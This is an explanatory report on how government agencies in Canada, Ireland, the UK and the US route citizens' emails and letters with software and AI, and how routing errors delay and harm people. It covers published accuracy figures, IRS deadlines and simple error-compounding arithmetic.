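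Chinook, a tool that displays an applicant's details in a spreadsheet, does not seem to use AI to decide applications, although news reports have suggested that it does. IRCC says that the tool contains no AI and makes no recommendations. Chinook may still affect how carefully officers read a file, but that is a different problem from automated sorting.

### Four million emails a year

IRCC also sorts its email with software that identifies what each client is asking about, so that the right staff can answer. The first version, in 2020, handled messages from people seeking exemption from pandemic travel restrictions. The department's support centre and more than 50 offices abroad now use the system for about four million emails a year.

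In its strategy, the department lists sorting client enquiries among the uses of AI but gives no accuracy figure for the email system. If the system misrouted 1% of emails, 40,000 a year would go to the wrong place. Most of these errors would probably cause only a delay. But an applicant might email a missing document or correct a mistake in her form, and if the message reached the wrong team, the officer could refuse her application without seeing it. She would then get a refusal letter about the missing document, and she and the officer might each believe the other had made the mistake.

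The only performance figure in the strategy for answering enquiries is for Quaid, a web chatbot that can answer about 80% of questions with prepared replies and no help from staff. The figure does not show how many of the replies were correct, and it does not cover the emails.

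## Sending queries to the right team at Irish Revenue and the UK Foreign Office

Canada's immigration department gives no accuracy figure for its email sorter, but two other agencies have given figures for software that does much the same job. Officials at Ireland's tax authority, the Revenue Commissioners ("Revenue"), say that nearly all its online queries now reach the right department. The UK Foreign Office (FCDO) reports that its main model picks the right category for about 60% of emails. Revenue's queries come from people who have logged in to ask about tax, while anyone with an email address can write to the FCDO about anything, so the gap doesn't mean that Revenue has much better software.

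### From menus to a text box

Taxpayers write to Revenue through a secure online service called MyEnquiries. In 2020, they all first had to choose from two menus, "Enquiry relates to" and then "More specifically", according to Revenue's user manual, *MyEnquiries* (2020). People who pay tax through their wages or pensions now type their question, and a language model identifies who should answer it. Businesses and tax agents use a separate portal, where they still choose from the menus, according to Revenue's current web page for the service, *MyEnquiries*.

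Two senior Revenue officials have given different figures for the improvement. Ross (2025), in *The tAIxman*, reports that Ruth Kennedy, one of the commissioners who run Revenue, told a 2024 summit that the share of queries reaching the correct department had risen from 70% to 98%. Vincent Duffy, the chief technology officer, put the old rate at 45–65% and the new one at 94–97% in eolas Magazine's *How Revenue uses AI to improve the user experience*.

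A misquotation seems unlikely, since the summit's organisers let everyone they quote review their comments before publication. Duffy appears to have spoken after Kennedy, so an improvement in accuracy over time probably doesn't explain why Kennedy's figure is higher.

The most likely explanation is that they were counting different things. Duffy described how often taxpayers used the portal correctly, which presumably means choosing the right menu options, while Kennedy described where the queries ended up. A taxpayer could choose the wrong option and still reach the right department if that department handled both subjects. Suppose 55 of every 100 taxpayers chose correctly, and another 15 chose a wrong option that led to the right department. Duffy's measure would give 55% and Kennedy's 70%. If the model now picks the right option for 95 of every 100 queries, and three of the five it gets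 wrong still reach the right department, the new figures would be 95% and 98%.

That is a guess, though it fits both sets of numbers. Neither official explained how Revenue identifies a misrouted query. The easiest way is to count queries that staff forward to another team, but this would miss any that the wrong team answered or closed, so the true figure could be somewhat below 98%.

### What a 2% error means

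Duffy said that Revenue handles about 1.5 million queries a year through the portal. The table applies each official's percentages to that number.

| Measure | Errors a year with menus | Errors a year with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Query reaches the wrong department (Kennedy) | 450,000 | 30,000 |
| Portal not used correctly (Duffy) | 525,000–825,000 | 45,000–90,000 |

The model prevents 14 out of 15 routing errors on Kennedy's figures, and more than four in five even on the least favourable reading of Duffy's. This is a large improvement for taxpayers, who no longer need to know how Revenue divides its work before asking it a question.

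The true number of queries is probably higher than 1.5 million. Revenue received 471,881 in the second quarter of 2025 (Revenue, 2025), 604,301 in the fourth (*Service Delivery Report Q4 2025*) and 689,480 in the first quarter of 2026 (*Service Delivery Report Q1 2026*, 2026). Those three quarters total nearly 1.77 million. If the third quarter of 2025 was similar, the annual total was about 2.35 million, and 2% of that is about 47,000. But some of these queries came from businesses and agents, who still use the menus, and Revenue does not publish the split. Duffy's figure may be older or may leave some users out.

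The quarterly reports don't give routing accuracy either. Yet the Irish government used the system as an example in its guidelines on AI in public services, according to Government of Ireland's *Minister Chambers launches guidelines on the use of AI*. A parliamentary committee also invited Revenue to discuss it at a hearing on successful AI programmes, according to RTÉ's *Passport Service, Revenue to discuss use of AI at Oireachtas committee*.

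### Waiting in the wrong queue

For most of the 30,000, the harm is a delay. Queries in 2021 took an average of 6.5 working days to complete and a median of two, according to a minister's answer to parliament published by Oireachtas (2022). The average was much higher because 9% of queries, or about 225,000, took more than 25 working days. Misrouted queries may have been common among these, but complicated ones would also have taken longer, and the minister did not separate the two.

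Revenue gives senders more information than most agencies do. Taxpayers can log in to see the status of a query and which division has it, but they can spot a routing error only if they know which division should have it. The status is little help, because "In Progress" means only that the query is in a queue, whether or not it is the right one.

She also can't tell as easily as before whether a reply is late. In 2022 Revenue's published standard was to deal with queries within 20 working days, or 25 at busy times. In a later manual, *MyEnquiries* (2025), Revenue promises only an answer "in the shortest timeframe possible". It has been testing estimated response times instead. In the first quarter of 2026 it applied them in 106,148 cases, about 14% of the number it answered, and met the estimate in 65.5% of them.

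About 36,600 of those replies came later than Revenue had estimated. If 2% of the 106,148 queries, or about 2,100, went to the wrong department, misrouting could explain at most 6% of the late replies. A late reply is therefore poor evidence of misrouting, and anyone whose query was misrouted would reasonably assume that Revenue was just busy.

### A solicitor's number

In February 2026 the professional body for Irish solicitors warned its members about a routing error caused by the registration number on a query rather than its wording. According to Law Society Gazette's *Taxation Committee highlights Revenue issue* (2026), some solicitors writing on behalf of clients were sending messages under their own registration number. These messages went to the wrong team, which then had to redirect them. Revenue asked solicitors to use the client's PPSN, the number that identifies a person to the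 Irish state, because it determines the right team.

A better language model would not fix this, because the missing information isn't in the text. Revenue's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists separate divisions for large companies, medium-sized ones, other businesses, the very wealthy, and people who live on wages or other personal income. The query "Has Revenue received my client's tax return?" could belong to any of these divisions, depending on who the client is.

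Changing the form might work better. Software could recognise a solicitor's number and ask whether the message concerns a client before sending it. It couldn't simply reject the number, because solicitors have tax affairs of their own.

The 2020 version of the form had a separate space for the client's number, but the number stayed there when an agent sent several enquiries in one session. An agent who forgot to change it would have sent the second client's question under the first client's number, and possibly to the first client's team. This mistake is harder to spot than a solicitor's number in the wrong place, because the number belongs to a real client and the form looks properly filled in.

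Attachments could cause similar trouble for a model that reads text. Under the 2020 manual, people could write up to 2,000 characters in the message box and had to attach anything longer. If the box rejected text pasted from another program, they had to attach the message and explain this in the box. Revenue does not say whether these rules still apply or whether its model opens attachments. If the rules still apply and the model does not open attachments, it could receive only "please see attached" in place of a detailed question.

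Outsiders cannot check how Revenue handles such cases because it withholds its staff instructions. The published version of *Routing of Enquiries and Working of Enquiries in iC* (2024) contains only a title, a date and a notice that freedom of information law does not require Revenue to publish the rest. Revenue may have good reasons to withhold parts of the document, but information about which team answers which question does not seem very sensitive.

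The solicitors' mistake came to light because people in the wrong teams noticed that the messages weren't theirs. Duffy said that a query must still go to a human after the software routes it, and Irish Examiner's *Citizens information website reports 20% fall in traffic* reports that Revenue told the committee it does not use AI for "tax-related decisions". But Kennedy told the 2024 summit that she would ultimately like AI to deal with 98% of queries. People could still make the decisions if the AI only answered questions. However, many of the people who now notice misdirected queries would no longer see them, so the answering software would need some way to detect them itself.

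### What the Foreign Office does with an email

The FCDO's tool handles every email sent to the department's main correspondence address, an average of 30,540 a month since the tool went live in March 2024. The emails include letters to ministers, messages from MPs and ordinary questions from the public. Before then, staff sorted the emails by hand and typed most of the details into a case system. A contractor, CEOX Services, built the tool after making a similar one for another department.

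Suppose a woman writes that police abroad have arrested her brother for overstaying his visa, and asks the foreign secretary to get someone from the embassy to visit him. Her email first has to get past the ordinary spam filter. Several models then examine it:

- One decides whether the email needs a response at all. FCDO runs it early, to catch offensive emails before other models spend time on them.
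- The main category model decides whether to forward the email to another department, suggest a standard reply, or log it as a case.
- Others choose a theme and sub-theme, and classify what the writer wants.
- A further group looks for details such as the writer's name and address, the minister she is writing to and any countries she mentions.

If the email is to become a case, a software robot enters the results in the case system, much as a clerk would. A member of the correspondence team then checks them and can correct any mistakes. Staff write and approve the replies.

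The model could misclassify the woman's email at the second step. FCDO gives visa enquiries as an example of mail that belongs with another department, and her email mentions a visa. If the model classified it as a question about visiting Britain, it would suggest sending it to the immigration authorities, who could not help her brother.

A mistake could be even harder to spot when FCDO sends a standard reply, which it uses for petitions and other repeat enquiries that have always received the same answer. Someone might copy a campaign's text about a war and add a final line saying that her mother is trapped in the war zone. If the model matched the email to the campaign and the reviewer missed the last line, she would get a courteous statement of government policy. She would know that it didn't answer her, but FCDO's records would show her email as answered.

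### From 0.73 to 0.34

FCDO publishes more about accuracy than DWP does for its letter scanner or Revenue for its routing. The table shows FCDO's figures, as of late 2025, for the models that classify emails. An accuracy of 1 means no errors.

| What the model decides | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Main category | 0.73 in one entry, about 0.34 in another | About 0.6 |
| Theme | 0.74 | Not available |
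| What the writer wants | None listed | 1 in acceptance testing |
| Whether a response is needed | None listed | 0.9 in acceptance testing |
| Type of case that a colleague has asked for | None listed | 0.95 in acceptance testing |

FCDO lists the older category model's accuracy as 0.7333, but next to the new model's score it says the old one "was found as ~0.34". It doesn't explain the difference or say which emails it used for either figure.

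The 0.73 most likely came from test examples and the 0.34 from real mail. The developers had only 454 training records for the category model, and had shortened each email to the part that indicated its category. If they tested the model on similar extracts, it never had to find the question in a long email that was mostly about something else. In a real email, the woman might describe her brother's job, his health and two unanswered phone calls before asking for a visit.

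A different mix of emails can have this effect even if the model itself doesn't change. Suppose a model gets 96% of easy emails right and 20% of hard ones, and let e be the share of emails that are easy:

accuracy = 0.96e + 0.2(1 − e)

The model would score 73% if 70% of the test emails were easy, and 34% if only 18% of the real emails were. These shares of easy emails are invented to match the published scores, but real mail probably contains more hard cases than examples that developers chose for being clear.

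Alternatively, FCDO may have changed its categories, or people may have started writing about different subjects after the developers collected their examples. FCDO may even have been referring to two different versions of the old model. In any of these cases, the test score would still have been a bad guide to later performance. The model would have put about 8,100 emails a month in the wrong category at 0.73 and about 20,200 at 0.34, two and a half times as many.

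At 0.6, the new model would get about 12,200 emails wrong. FCDO gives this figure alongside the 0.34, so it probably measured both in the same way, and the improvement is likely to be real. The share of emails with every label right must be below 60%, unless the other models make no mistakes on emails whose category is correct. Some of the 40% counted as wrong may be matters of opinion, though. An email about a visa and a prisoner could reasonably go in either category, and FCDO does not report how often two members of staff would agree.

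The other scores in the last column deserve more caution because they come from acceptance testing, in which users try out a system before it goes into service. FCDO does not say how many emails the users tried, so the perfect score for working out what the writer wants could be based on a thousand emails or on ten. If the older category model really did lose more than half its accuracy on real mail, the newer models may lose some accuracy too, although nobody outside FCDO can say how much.

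The new category model is GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model that is now well behind the best available, so FCDO could probably do better than 0.6 by replacing it. But depending on a supplier's models also has drawbacks. In eolas Magazine's *Transforming the delivery of services with AI*, Kennedy said that Revenue had needed to change some of its models because the supplier had changed what it was doing. Microsoft, whose platform FCDO uses, releases fixes and improvements every week. FCDO runs weekly automatic tests, but describes them as checking for errors in the software robot's work, so they might not detect an update that made the category model worse while the robot carried on normally.

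### Names and addresses

FCDO sensibly names wrong data in the case system, such as an incorrect name or email address, as the tool's key risk. If the tool saves the wrong address, FCDO may send its reply to a stranger or to an address nobody uses, and then close the case. FCDO would think it had answered the person who wrote in, who would feel ignored.

The older model that extracts the sender's details from the top of an email missed about a third of them, and about one in seven of those it extracted were wrong. The developers had trained it on 83 examples, including some uncommon names to help it recognise such names. They trained another older model, for greetings, on six examples. A missing name is a safer error than a wrong address because a reviewer can see the gap and fill it in, while a wrong address looks much like a right one. FCDO has since added a newer model for correspondents'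 details but has no detailed accuracy figures for it.

### "No response required"

Wrongly labelling an email as needing no response leaves the sender worse off than any other labelling error, if the reviewer agrees with the label. If the model did as well on real mail as in testing, an accuracy of 0.9 would mean about 3,050 errors a month. Those could all be abusive or pointless emails passed on to staff, who would lose a little time, or all emails that deserved an answer but were labelled as needing none, or any mix of the two. And if one email in ten needs no response, a program that never used the label would also score 0.9.

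Angry emails are harder to classify, because offensive language is one of the grounds for the label. The woman might write again after a month of silence, call the embassy staff useless cowards, and ask once more when someone will visit her brother. The model gives a reason for its answer and cites part of the email in support, which should help a reviewer check it quickly. But if it cited the insult, the reviewer would see that first and might not look for her question about the visit.

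### Letters that the supplier's filter blocks

Microsoft filters the newer models' inputs and outputs. If the filter flags text as offensive or too sensitive, the model returns nothing useful, so FCDO classes the email as offensive and staff can review it by hand.

This is a reasonable way to stop emails getting stuck, but it mislabels some of them. Such filters screen for violent or sexual content, and people write to a foreign ministry about torture, rape and war. If the woman described in detail how guards had beaten her brother, the filter might block her email, and the tool would then put it in the same category as abuse from strangers. A more explicit account is more likely to be blocked. FCDO does not say how often this mislabelling happens.

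A separate label, such as "blocked by filter", would be easy to add. Reviewers would then know that no model had assessed the email, whereas "offensive" suggests that one had classified it. FCDO could also count these emails and prioritise them, since a text too disturbing for the filter may well come from someone in serious trouble.

### Reviewing 1,450 emails a day

All of these errors matter less if someone reads the email properly, and FCDO says that staff review every email after triage. Assuming 21 working days a month, they would have to review about 1,450 emails a day. That would take about three full-time staff at one minute per email, or 16 at five minutes. FCDO does not publish the size of the team, but it says the tool saves several hours per day for multiple team members, so the reviews presumably take less time than the old manual sorting.

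Staff can see within a minute that an email about a prisoner is not a visa enquiry, but in that time they may miss one line about someone's mother at the end of a long petition. The category model's poor accuracy may help here, because staff who have to correct four labels in ten will not get into the habit of trusting them. They could become less careful with a model that was right 98% of the time.

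The reviewers' corrections could also show how accurate each model is on real mail, including how often staff overturn "no response required". FCDO says a project team monitors the tool's performance, so the team may already count these corrections. But the tool deletes its data after 60 days. Letters that become cases stay in the case system, but an email that someone decided not to answer may never be entered there. If the sender complained three months later, FCDO might still have the email, but perhaps not the label or the model's explanation for it.

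## Taxpayers' letters and automatic notices at the US Internal Revenue Service

If IRS staff misfile a taxpayer's reply, the agency's computers may continue processing her case as if she had never written. Some letters to the IRS have to meet a legal deadline, so a second letter may come too late, whereas someone whose email the UK Foreign Office misfiles can usually write again. A taxpayer may write to answer a proposed change to her tax, to contest a correction the IRS has already made, or to send proof of something the IRS doubts, such as a child's identity. The IRS gets about 35 million letters and non-tax forms a year, according to *An Assessment of the IRS's Implementation of the Zero Paper Initiative* (2026) by TIGTA, the Treasury inspector general who audits the IRS.

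### Sixty days to object, ninety days to petition

When the IRS finds what it calls a "math error" on a return, it can correct the return and bill the taxpayer at once. The term also covers errors that aren't arithmetic, such as a missing or invalid Social Security number for a child. Wilson (2026), in *New Law Brings Transparency to "Math Error" Notices*, explains that the IRS makes these corrections without sending a notice of deficiency, the formal letter it normally has to send before it can charge more tax.

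The taxpayer has 60 days to ask the IRS to reverse the correction. If she asks in time, the IRS must reverse it, even if it still thinks the correction was right, and must send a notice of deficiency if it wants to make the same change again. If she doesn't, the bill stands, and she may have to pay it before she can dispute it in court, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Objectives Report to Congress* (2026). The Taxpayer Advocate Service is an independent office inside the IRS that helps taxpayers and reports their problems to Congress.

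Under the U.S. Code's *Restrictions applicable to deficiencies; petition to Tax Court*, a taxpayer who receives a notice of deficiency has 90 days to petition the US Tax Court, or 150 if she is abroad. The 90 days run from the date of the notice, even if it takes weeks to arrive. The Pro Bono Desk Manual's *Petition Timeliness*, a guide for lawyers with low-income clients, warns that the IRS can begin to seize property after a missed deadline. The taxpayer can then get into court only by paying the tax and suing for a refund, which few of those clients can afford.

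| | "Math error" correction | Notice of deficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 60 days | 90 days (150 abroad) |
| Does a letter to the IRS stop the clock? | Yes, if it asks in time for a reversal | No, only a petition to the Tax Court does |
| What happens when time runs out? | The bill stands | The IRS charges the tax and sends a bill |

The Tax Court applies the 90-day limit strictly. Hallmark Research Collective, a California company, filed its petition at 9:36 p.m. on 2 September 2021, one day late, and explained that its accountant had caught COVID-19. The U.S. Tax Court's (2022) opinion quotes the IRS's notice, which states that the time limit "can't be extended or suspended, even for reasonable cause". The Tax Adviser's *90-day deadline for filing Tax Court petition in deficiency case is jurisdictional* reports that the court treats the deadline as jurisdictional, meaning it has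 no power to hear a late case.

A federal appeals court was more lenient in the case of Isobel and David Culp, whose lawyers defended the ruling before the Supreme Court in Roberts, Sherry and colleagues' *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2024). The Supreme Court declined to take the case, so whether a late petition can be excused can depend on where the taxpayer lives. The House of Representatives has passed a bill that would let Tax Court judges excuse a late petition for good cause, such as a medical emergency, but it was still before the Senate in June 2026.

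Misrouting a reply to a notice of deficiency can do harm even though the reply doesn't extend the deadline for filing a petition. An examiner who reads it on day 40 may agree with the taxpayer, or at least tell her that she still needs to file. If the letter is in the wrong queue until day 100, the advice comes after the deadline.

### A timely reply, day by day

In a hypothetical case, a school bus driver claims a $2,200 child tax credit and expects an $800 refund. The IRS's software cannot match her daughter's Social Security number, so it removes the credit and turns the refund into a $1,400 bill.

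| Day | Date in 2026 | What happens | What is on her account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 March | The IRS sends a "math error" notice | A bill for $1,400 |
| 15 | 17 March | She posts a letter asking for a reversal, with copies of her return and her daughter's Social Security card | No change |
| 21 | 23 March | A clerk opens the envelope, finds the return on top and files everything as an amended return | An amended return, waiting |
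| 60 | 1 May | The time for asking ends | No request for a reversal |
| 70 | 11 May | Software sends the next notice, with interest added | A second bill |
| 80 | 21 May | She gets through by phone, and an employee tells her to wait for the amended return | No change |
| 150 | 30 July | A reviewer opens the file and finds her letter | A request for a reversal, if the reviewer recognises it |

If the clerk had filed the letter correctly, staff could have held the second notice until someone read the letter. The employee on day 80 has no reason to suspect a mistake, because amended returns often take months. The driver was also lucky to reach anyone, since during the 2026 filing season staff answered 31% of calls to the IRS's line for people who owe money, after an average wait of 45 minutes.

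She still has her legal right, because the IRS received her request on day 21. But the reviewer has to notice that the "amended return" is really a request and that it arrived on time. If the reviewer processed it as an ordinary amended return and rejected it, she would be left with the bill and might have to pay it before any court would hear her. She might also pay the $1,400 in May just to stop the notices. The account would then show the bill as paid, and nobody would have a reason to look for her letter.

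The Taxpayer Advocate Service warns that if the IRS is slow to process a letter, its automated systems could start to collect the tax, increase penalties or hold a refund, but does not estimate how often this happens.

### Clearer notices since November 2026

The IRS corrects "math errors" on millions of tax returns, and its notices about these corrections have often been hard to understand. Some listed several possible errors without identifying the actual one. More than five million notices about a pandemic tax credit left out the taxpayer's right to contest the change within 60 days.

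*Public Law 119–39* (2025) requires IRS notices sent after 25 November 2026 to name the specific error and its line on the return, show the IRS's recalculation, and print the deadline in bold 14-point type beside the taxpayer's address. The law also gave the IRS until May 2026 to let people request a reversal by phone, online or in person as well as in writing.

The phone option may help the bus driver more than the bold type. She understood the notice and replied in time, but her letter was misrouted in the mailroom. An employee who takes a request by phone can record it as a request immediately. The law also requires the IRS to write to a taxpayer once it has decided to reverse a correction, but not to acknowledge receiving a request. A taxpayer who writes and hears nothing for two months still can't tell whether her letter is in a queue or in the wrong file.

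### Unopened mail in the pandemic

Even without AI, the IRS has sent a huge number of notices to people whose replies it had not read. It closed its mail-processing centres in spring 2020, and millions of envelopes piled up unopened. Its computers kept sending reminders, including to people whose replies or cheques were in those envelopes. The IRS suspended three kinds of reminder for unpaid tax that August but resumed them in the autumn. In February 2022, still facing a large backlog, it suspended more than a dozen kinds of automatic letter. It could not stop them all because the law requires it to send some notices within a set time.

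Stopping the reminders also caused problems for people who did owe money, because penalties on their debts kept growing while they heard nothing. The IRS later waived about $1 billion in penalties for some 4.7 million taxpayers.

The software that sends notices treats an unopened or misfiled reply the same as no reply. A pandemic backlog affects millions of people at once, so Congress and the press hear about it and the IRS can suspend a whole class of notices. But if one person's letter is misfiled, the IRS would have to find it before it knew which notice to stop.

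### The letters still waiting

The IRS had about 3.3 million pieces of correspondence waiting in April 2026, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service. About 2.9 million of them were with Accounts Management, the unit that handles most letters and phone calls. Of those, about 1.8 million (63%) were "overaged", the IRS's term for work that has waited too long. A year earlier the unit had 3.4 million pieces, 67% of them overaged, so the backlog seems to have improved slightly.

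However, these totals probably include amended returns, because the Service's separate counts of amended returns (2.0 million) and other cases (1.3 million) add up to 3.3 million. The backlog of amended returns fell by about 600,000 over the year. The other cases, which include ordinary letters, rose by two thirds, from 749,000 to about 1.25 million.

A delay can cost a taxpayer money even when she faces no deadline. If the IRS doubts a dependant's identification number, it can hold part of her refund until it has processed her proof. She may send the documents the day after she gets the notice and still wait months for money she might need for rent.

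The IRS can't easily clear the backlog by moving staff, because the same employees answer letters and phones. When the IRS aimed for very good phone service in early 2023, these employees spent up to 34% of their time waiting for calls. The Taxpayer Advocate Service calculates that they could have closed more than 1.5 million cases in those hours. In 2026 the IRS accepted worse phone service so that staff could process more paper. This was probably the right choice for people with letters in the queue, but someone like the bus driver then had more trouble finding out what had happened to her letter.

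### Scanning 90 million pieces of mail

The IRS says it spends more than $600 million a year processing about 90 million pieces of mail, including tax returns. In the 2025 filing season, paper made up 6% of individual returns but 72% of the cost of processing them, according to *The IRS Has Made Limited Progress Achieving Paperless Processing* (2026), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). TIGTA expects digitising to make processing faster and more accurate, and the IRS expects to save about $40 million a year by digitising old stored documents. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Modernize IRS Processing to Increase Efficiency and Improve the Taxpayer Experience* says paper also delays refunds and lengthens phone queues. Taxpayers can already upload replies through a web page, but staff still have to process them by hand.

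The IRS spent nearly $61 million on its own system for paperless processing and was about to test it in April 2025, when it was told to stop. It then began the Zero Paper Initiative, which covers tax returns, letters and the forms on which employers and banks report people's income. In September 2025, four contractors won contracts worth about $2.3 billion over five years to scan documents, extract the data and send it to the IRS.

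Both the IRS and its contractors have had staffing problems. The IRS shrank from about 102,000 employees to 74,000 in roughly a year. It had approval to hire about 2,200 people to process returns in the 2026 filing season, but only 453 had started by late January. The contractors struggled to recruit because many applicants could not wait four or five weeks for a background check. By mid-December 2025, the IRS had cleared 1,088 of the 1,402 people the contractors had put forward. The head of the Taxpayer Advocate Service has also warned that outsourcing puts taxpayers' data at risk, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Taxpayer Data at Risk as IRS Outsources Processing* (2026).

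In the 2026 filing season, the contractors digitised about 94% of the two main payroll tax forms that employers filed on paper, up from 11% a year earlier, and 28% of individual returns, up from less than 1%. But the number of items that needed manual work rose from 9 million to 10.5 million. Contractors can't fix some problems that IRS employees can fix while processing paper, so those returns get stuck at a later stage. The number of suspended returns rose from 3.4 million to 5.4 million, partly for this reason and partly because of fraud checks and other causes.

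Scanning gets a letter into the computer sooner, but if the scanning firm can't tell what the taxpayer wants, an IRS employee still has to work it out.

### Sorting letters by machine

The contractors' work on letters is at a much earlier stage than their work on returns. TIGTA reported in May 2026 that the contractors were testing a limited set of cases. The IRS planned to start sending the contractors letters, income forms or both after the filing season, but had not set a date.

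According to the summary of the same report, the IRS had identified about 8,000 "correspondence documents" that contractors could process digitally. The body of the report calls them "IRS notices". These are presumably 8,000 kinds of document, since the IRS receives more individual letters than that in a morning. If so, the right queue for a reply may depend on which of thousands of notices the taxpayer is answering. Identifying the notice should be easy when she encloses it, because the software can read its number, but much harder when she sends only a handwritten page that begins "I got your letter about my daughter".

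IRS staff still open the mail, sort it and ship it to the contractors. The clerk who misfiled the bus driver's letter would have done so before anyone scanned it. The IRS wants taxpayers to eventually send paper straight to the contractors, who would then also do this first sorting.

The IRS also plans to use AI to route documents after scanning. FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* describes "Zero Paper AI Routing for Digitalization", a tool that was not yet in use in early 2026. It could choose a destination for each document as it comes in, or generate "routing logic dictionaries", presumably lists of fixed rules. Fixed rules would be easier to check, but a model that decides letter by letter might handle handwritten letters better. The expected benefits include fewer errors and bottlenecks, and the IRS says the tool will adapt easily when routing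 processes change.

The IRS does not seem to have published an accuracy figure for sorting letters, whether by staff or by software. The nearest figure is the accuracy of scanned paper returns, which fell from 92% in 2024 to 87% in 2025 and 85% in 2026. This is a poor guide to letters, because reading numbers from boxes on a form is different from working out what someone wants. If the IRS matched the 98% that Irish Revenue reports for its online queries, it would still misroute 700,000 of its 35 million letters and forms a year. Many of those would have no deadline, but nobody has published the share that would have one.

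### An incomplete list of AI tools

Federal agencies must keep an inventory of their AI tools, which could help outsiders learn how the IRS sorts mail. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the IRS listed 126 uses of AI in June 2025, but 65 of them were exempt from public reporting. GAO found at least one problem in 62 of the 126 entries. More than a quarter of all entries omitted the expected benefit, and nearly a tenth omitted the tool's status or stage of development.

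Some tools were missing altogether, and the examples GAO found came from contractors. IRS officials had not known that ID.me, the company that verifies taxpayers' identities online, was using AI. The criminal investigation unit had also left out several tools it used under contract. Officials said contracts usually describe the result the IRS wants rather than the technology, so a search for "AI" may miss contracts that involve it. As of May 2025, the IRS had not reviewed its existing contracts to see which involved AI.

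The team that maintains the AI inventory had lost over three quarters of its staff and stopped checking the quality of entries in early 2025. The IRS has since accepted all of GAO's recommendations, and its February 2026 policy states more clearly when the rules cover AI from outside suppliers. If the people who manage the Zero Paper contracts do not apply that policy, a contractor could use AI to sort taxpayers' letters without the tool appearing in the inventory.

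## How one routing error grows as a case moves through an agency

The clerk who misfiled the bus driver's letter made one mistake, but most of the harm came later, from automatic notices and months in the wrong queue. Simple arithmetic shows which parts of an agency's process make such an error worse, and by how much. Many of the numbers in the examples below are invented, because agencies seldom publish the real ones.

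### Four steps, each 98% accurate

Suppose four things have to go right with a letter. The scanner must produce readable text, software must match it to the right person, a classifier must pick the right team, and a caseworker there must notice what the writer wants. If errors at the different steps are independent, meaning that a mistake at one makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely, the accuracies multiply:

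chance that everything goes right = a₁ × a₂ × a₃ × a₄

If each step is 98% accurate, 92.2% of letters are handled correctly throughout. The agency could truthfully say that every part of its system was 98% accurate while nearly eight letters in 100 went wrong. If the classifier were right only 60% of the time, like the Foreign Office's main category model, the share handled correctly would fall to 56%, even with the other steps at 98%.

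Errors are rarely independent, though. Faint handwriting can confuse the scanner, the matching software and the classifier in turn. Such overlap reduces the share of letters that go wrong, which would be 8% if the four steps never failed on the same letter and 2% if they all failed on exactly the same letters.

But when later steps are supposed to catch earlier mistakes, overlap in what they miss lets more errors through. At the Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), a supervisor and then a records management officer must approve an employee's finding that a packet of mail is unidentifiable. Suppose the employee is wrong about 100 packets, and the supervisor and the officer each independently catch 80% of the mistakes they see. Four packets get through. But if half the packets can be identified only in a records system that neither reviewer can open, those 50 all get through, along with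 two of the others, for a total of 52.

The VA Office of Inspector General interviewed four Veterans Benefits Administration supervisors responsible for this work and found that two had no access to the medical records system that staff were supposed to search. The records management officer, who signed third, only had to confirm that the first two signers had recorded a search, so the third signature added very little.

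A case can also fail at the last step, after staff have done the harder work correctly. VBA staff assemble letters to veterans in an application and click "send" to pass them to a printing company. The VA Office of Inspector General found that about 2.1 million of these packages, created between January 2018 and October 2022, were still unsent in November 2022. Some may have been duplicates or drafts, but a veteran waiting for one of the others had no way to know it existed.

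### Under a day on average, 33 days for those affected

A letter in the wrong queue stays there until someone reads it and redirects it. Let a be the share of letters that reach the right team first time, w the number of days a letter loses in each wrong queue, and r the probability that each redirection is right. A misrouted letter always loses w days in the first wrong queue. With probability 1 − r it goes to a second wrong queue and loses another w days, and so on:

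delay for a misrouted letter = w + (1 − r)w + (1 − r)²w + … = w ÷ r

average delay across all letters = (1 − a) × w ÷ r

One Irish Revenue official put first-time routing accuracy at 98%. If each wrong queue adds 30 days and each redirection has a 90% chance of being right, a misrouted letter is delayed by 33 days on average. At 98% accuracy, the average delay across all letters is only two thirds of a day. The table shows what happens to 100,000 letters under these assumptions.

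| Wrong queues | Letters | Days lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98,000 | 0 |
| One | 1,800 | 30 |
| Two | 180 | 60 |
| Three or more | 20 | 90 or more |

If replies used to take ten days on average, they now take 10.7, and a manager could easily attribute the increase to a busy month. The median would hardly change. Yet 2,000 people have waited at least an extra month, long enough to miss a deadline or fall behind with the rent.

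An agency can serve most people well while a few wait a very long time. VBA completed about 433,000 claims from May to July 2022, most of them within 125 days. That August, 10,541 claims that were at least a year old were still waiting in its national queue, and a statistic about completed claims does not include them.

The formula treats every redirection as equally likely to succeed, which is probably too optimistic. A letter often goes to the wrong team because it is hard to place (it may cover two benefits, for example), and the person who redirects it faces the same difficulty. If r is 50% for such letters, they lose 60 days on average, and a quarter of them pass through three or more wrong queues.

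Software companies have a similar problem with fault reports, which researchers have studied in more detail than government mail. A large cloud service may have hundreds or thousands of teams, and *DeepTriage* (2020) describes fault reports passing repeatedly between them before reaching the right one. *Towards Effective Bug Triage with Software Data Reduction Techniques* (2017) cites a finding that more than 37% of manually assigned reports changed hands. In an extreme case from Google's Chromium project, described in *A multi-label, dual-output deep neural network for automated bug triaging* (2019), a report about a login problem passed through over 30 developers and took more than two years to solve. Fewer handoffs can also cause long delays. According to *Dependency Aware Incident Linking in Large Cloud Systems* (2024), a study by Chen and others found that choosing the wrong team could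 delay a repair up to tenfold.

Marking each item with its destination is part of the remedy. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that 90.7% of the incidents detected by automatic monitors reached the right team first time. Of the generative AI incidents that people detected, 14.3% had to change teams. The monitors did better partly because they put the name of the failing service in the report's title. A benefits agency could similarly print a code on its forms and reply slips, although this wouldn't help people who write on blank paper.

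Routing software can send an item to the right team too early. At the telecoms company Ericsson, such software sometimes sent bug reports straight to engineers who could not start until other teams had investigated, according to *Adopting Automated Bug Assignment in Practice* (2022). Those engineers said that correct routing saved them work but that more misrouting would create extra work. A benefits agency would have the same problem if its software sent claims to a decision-maker before the medical evidence arrived.

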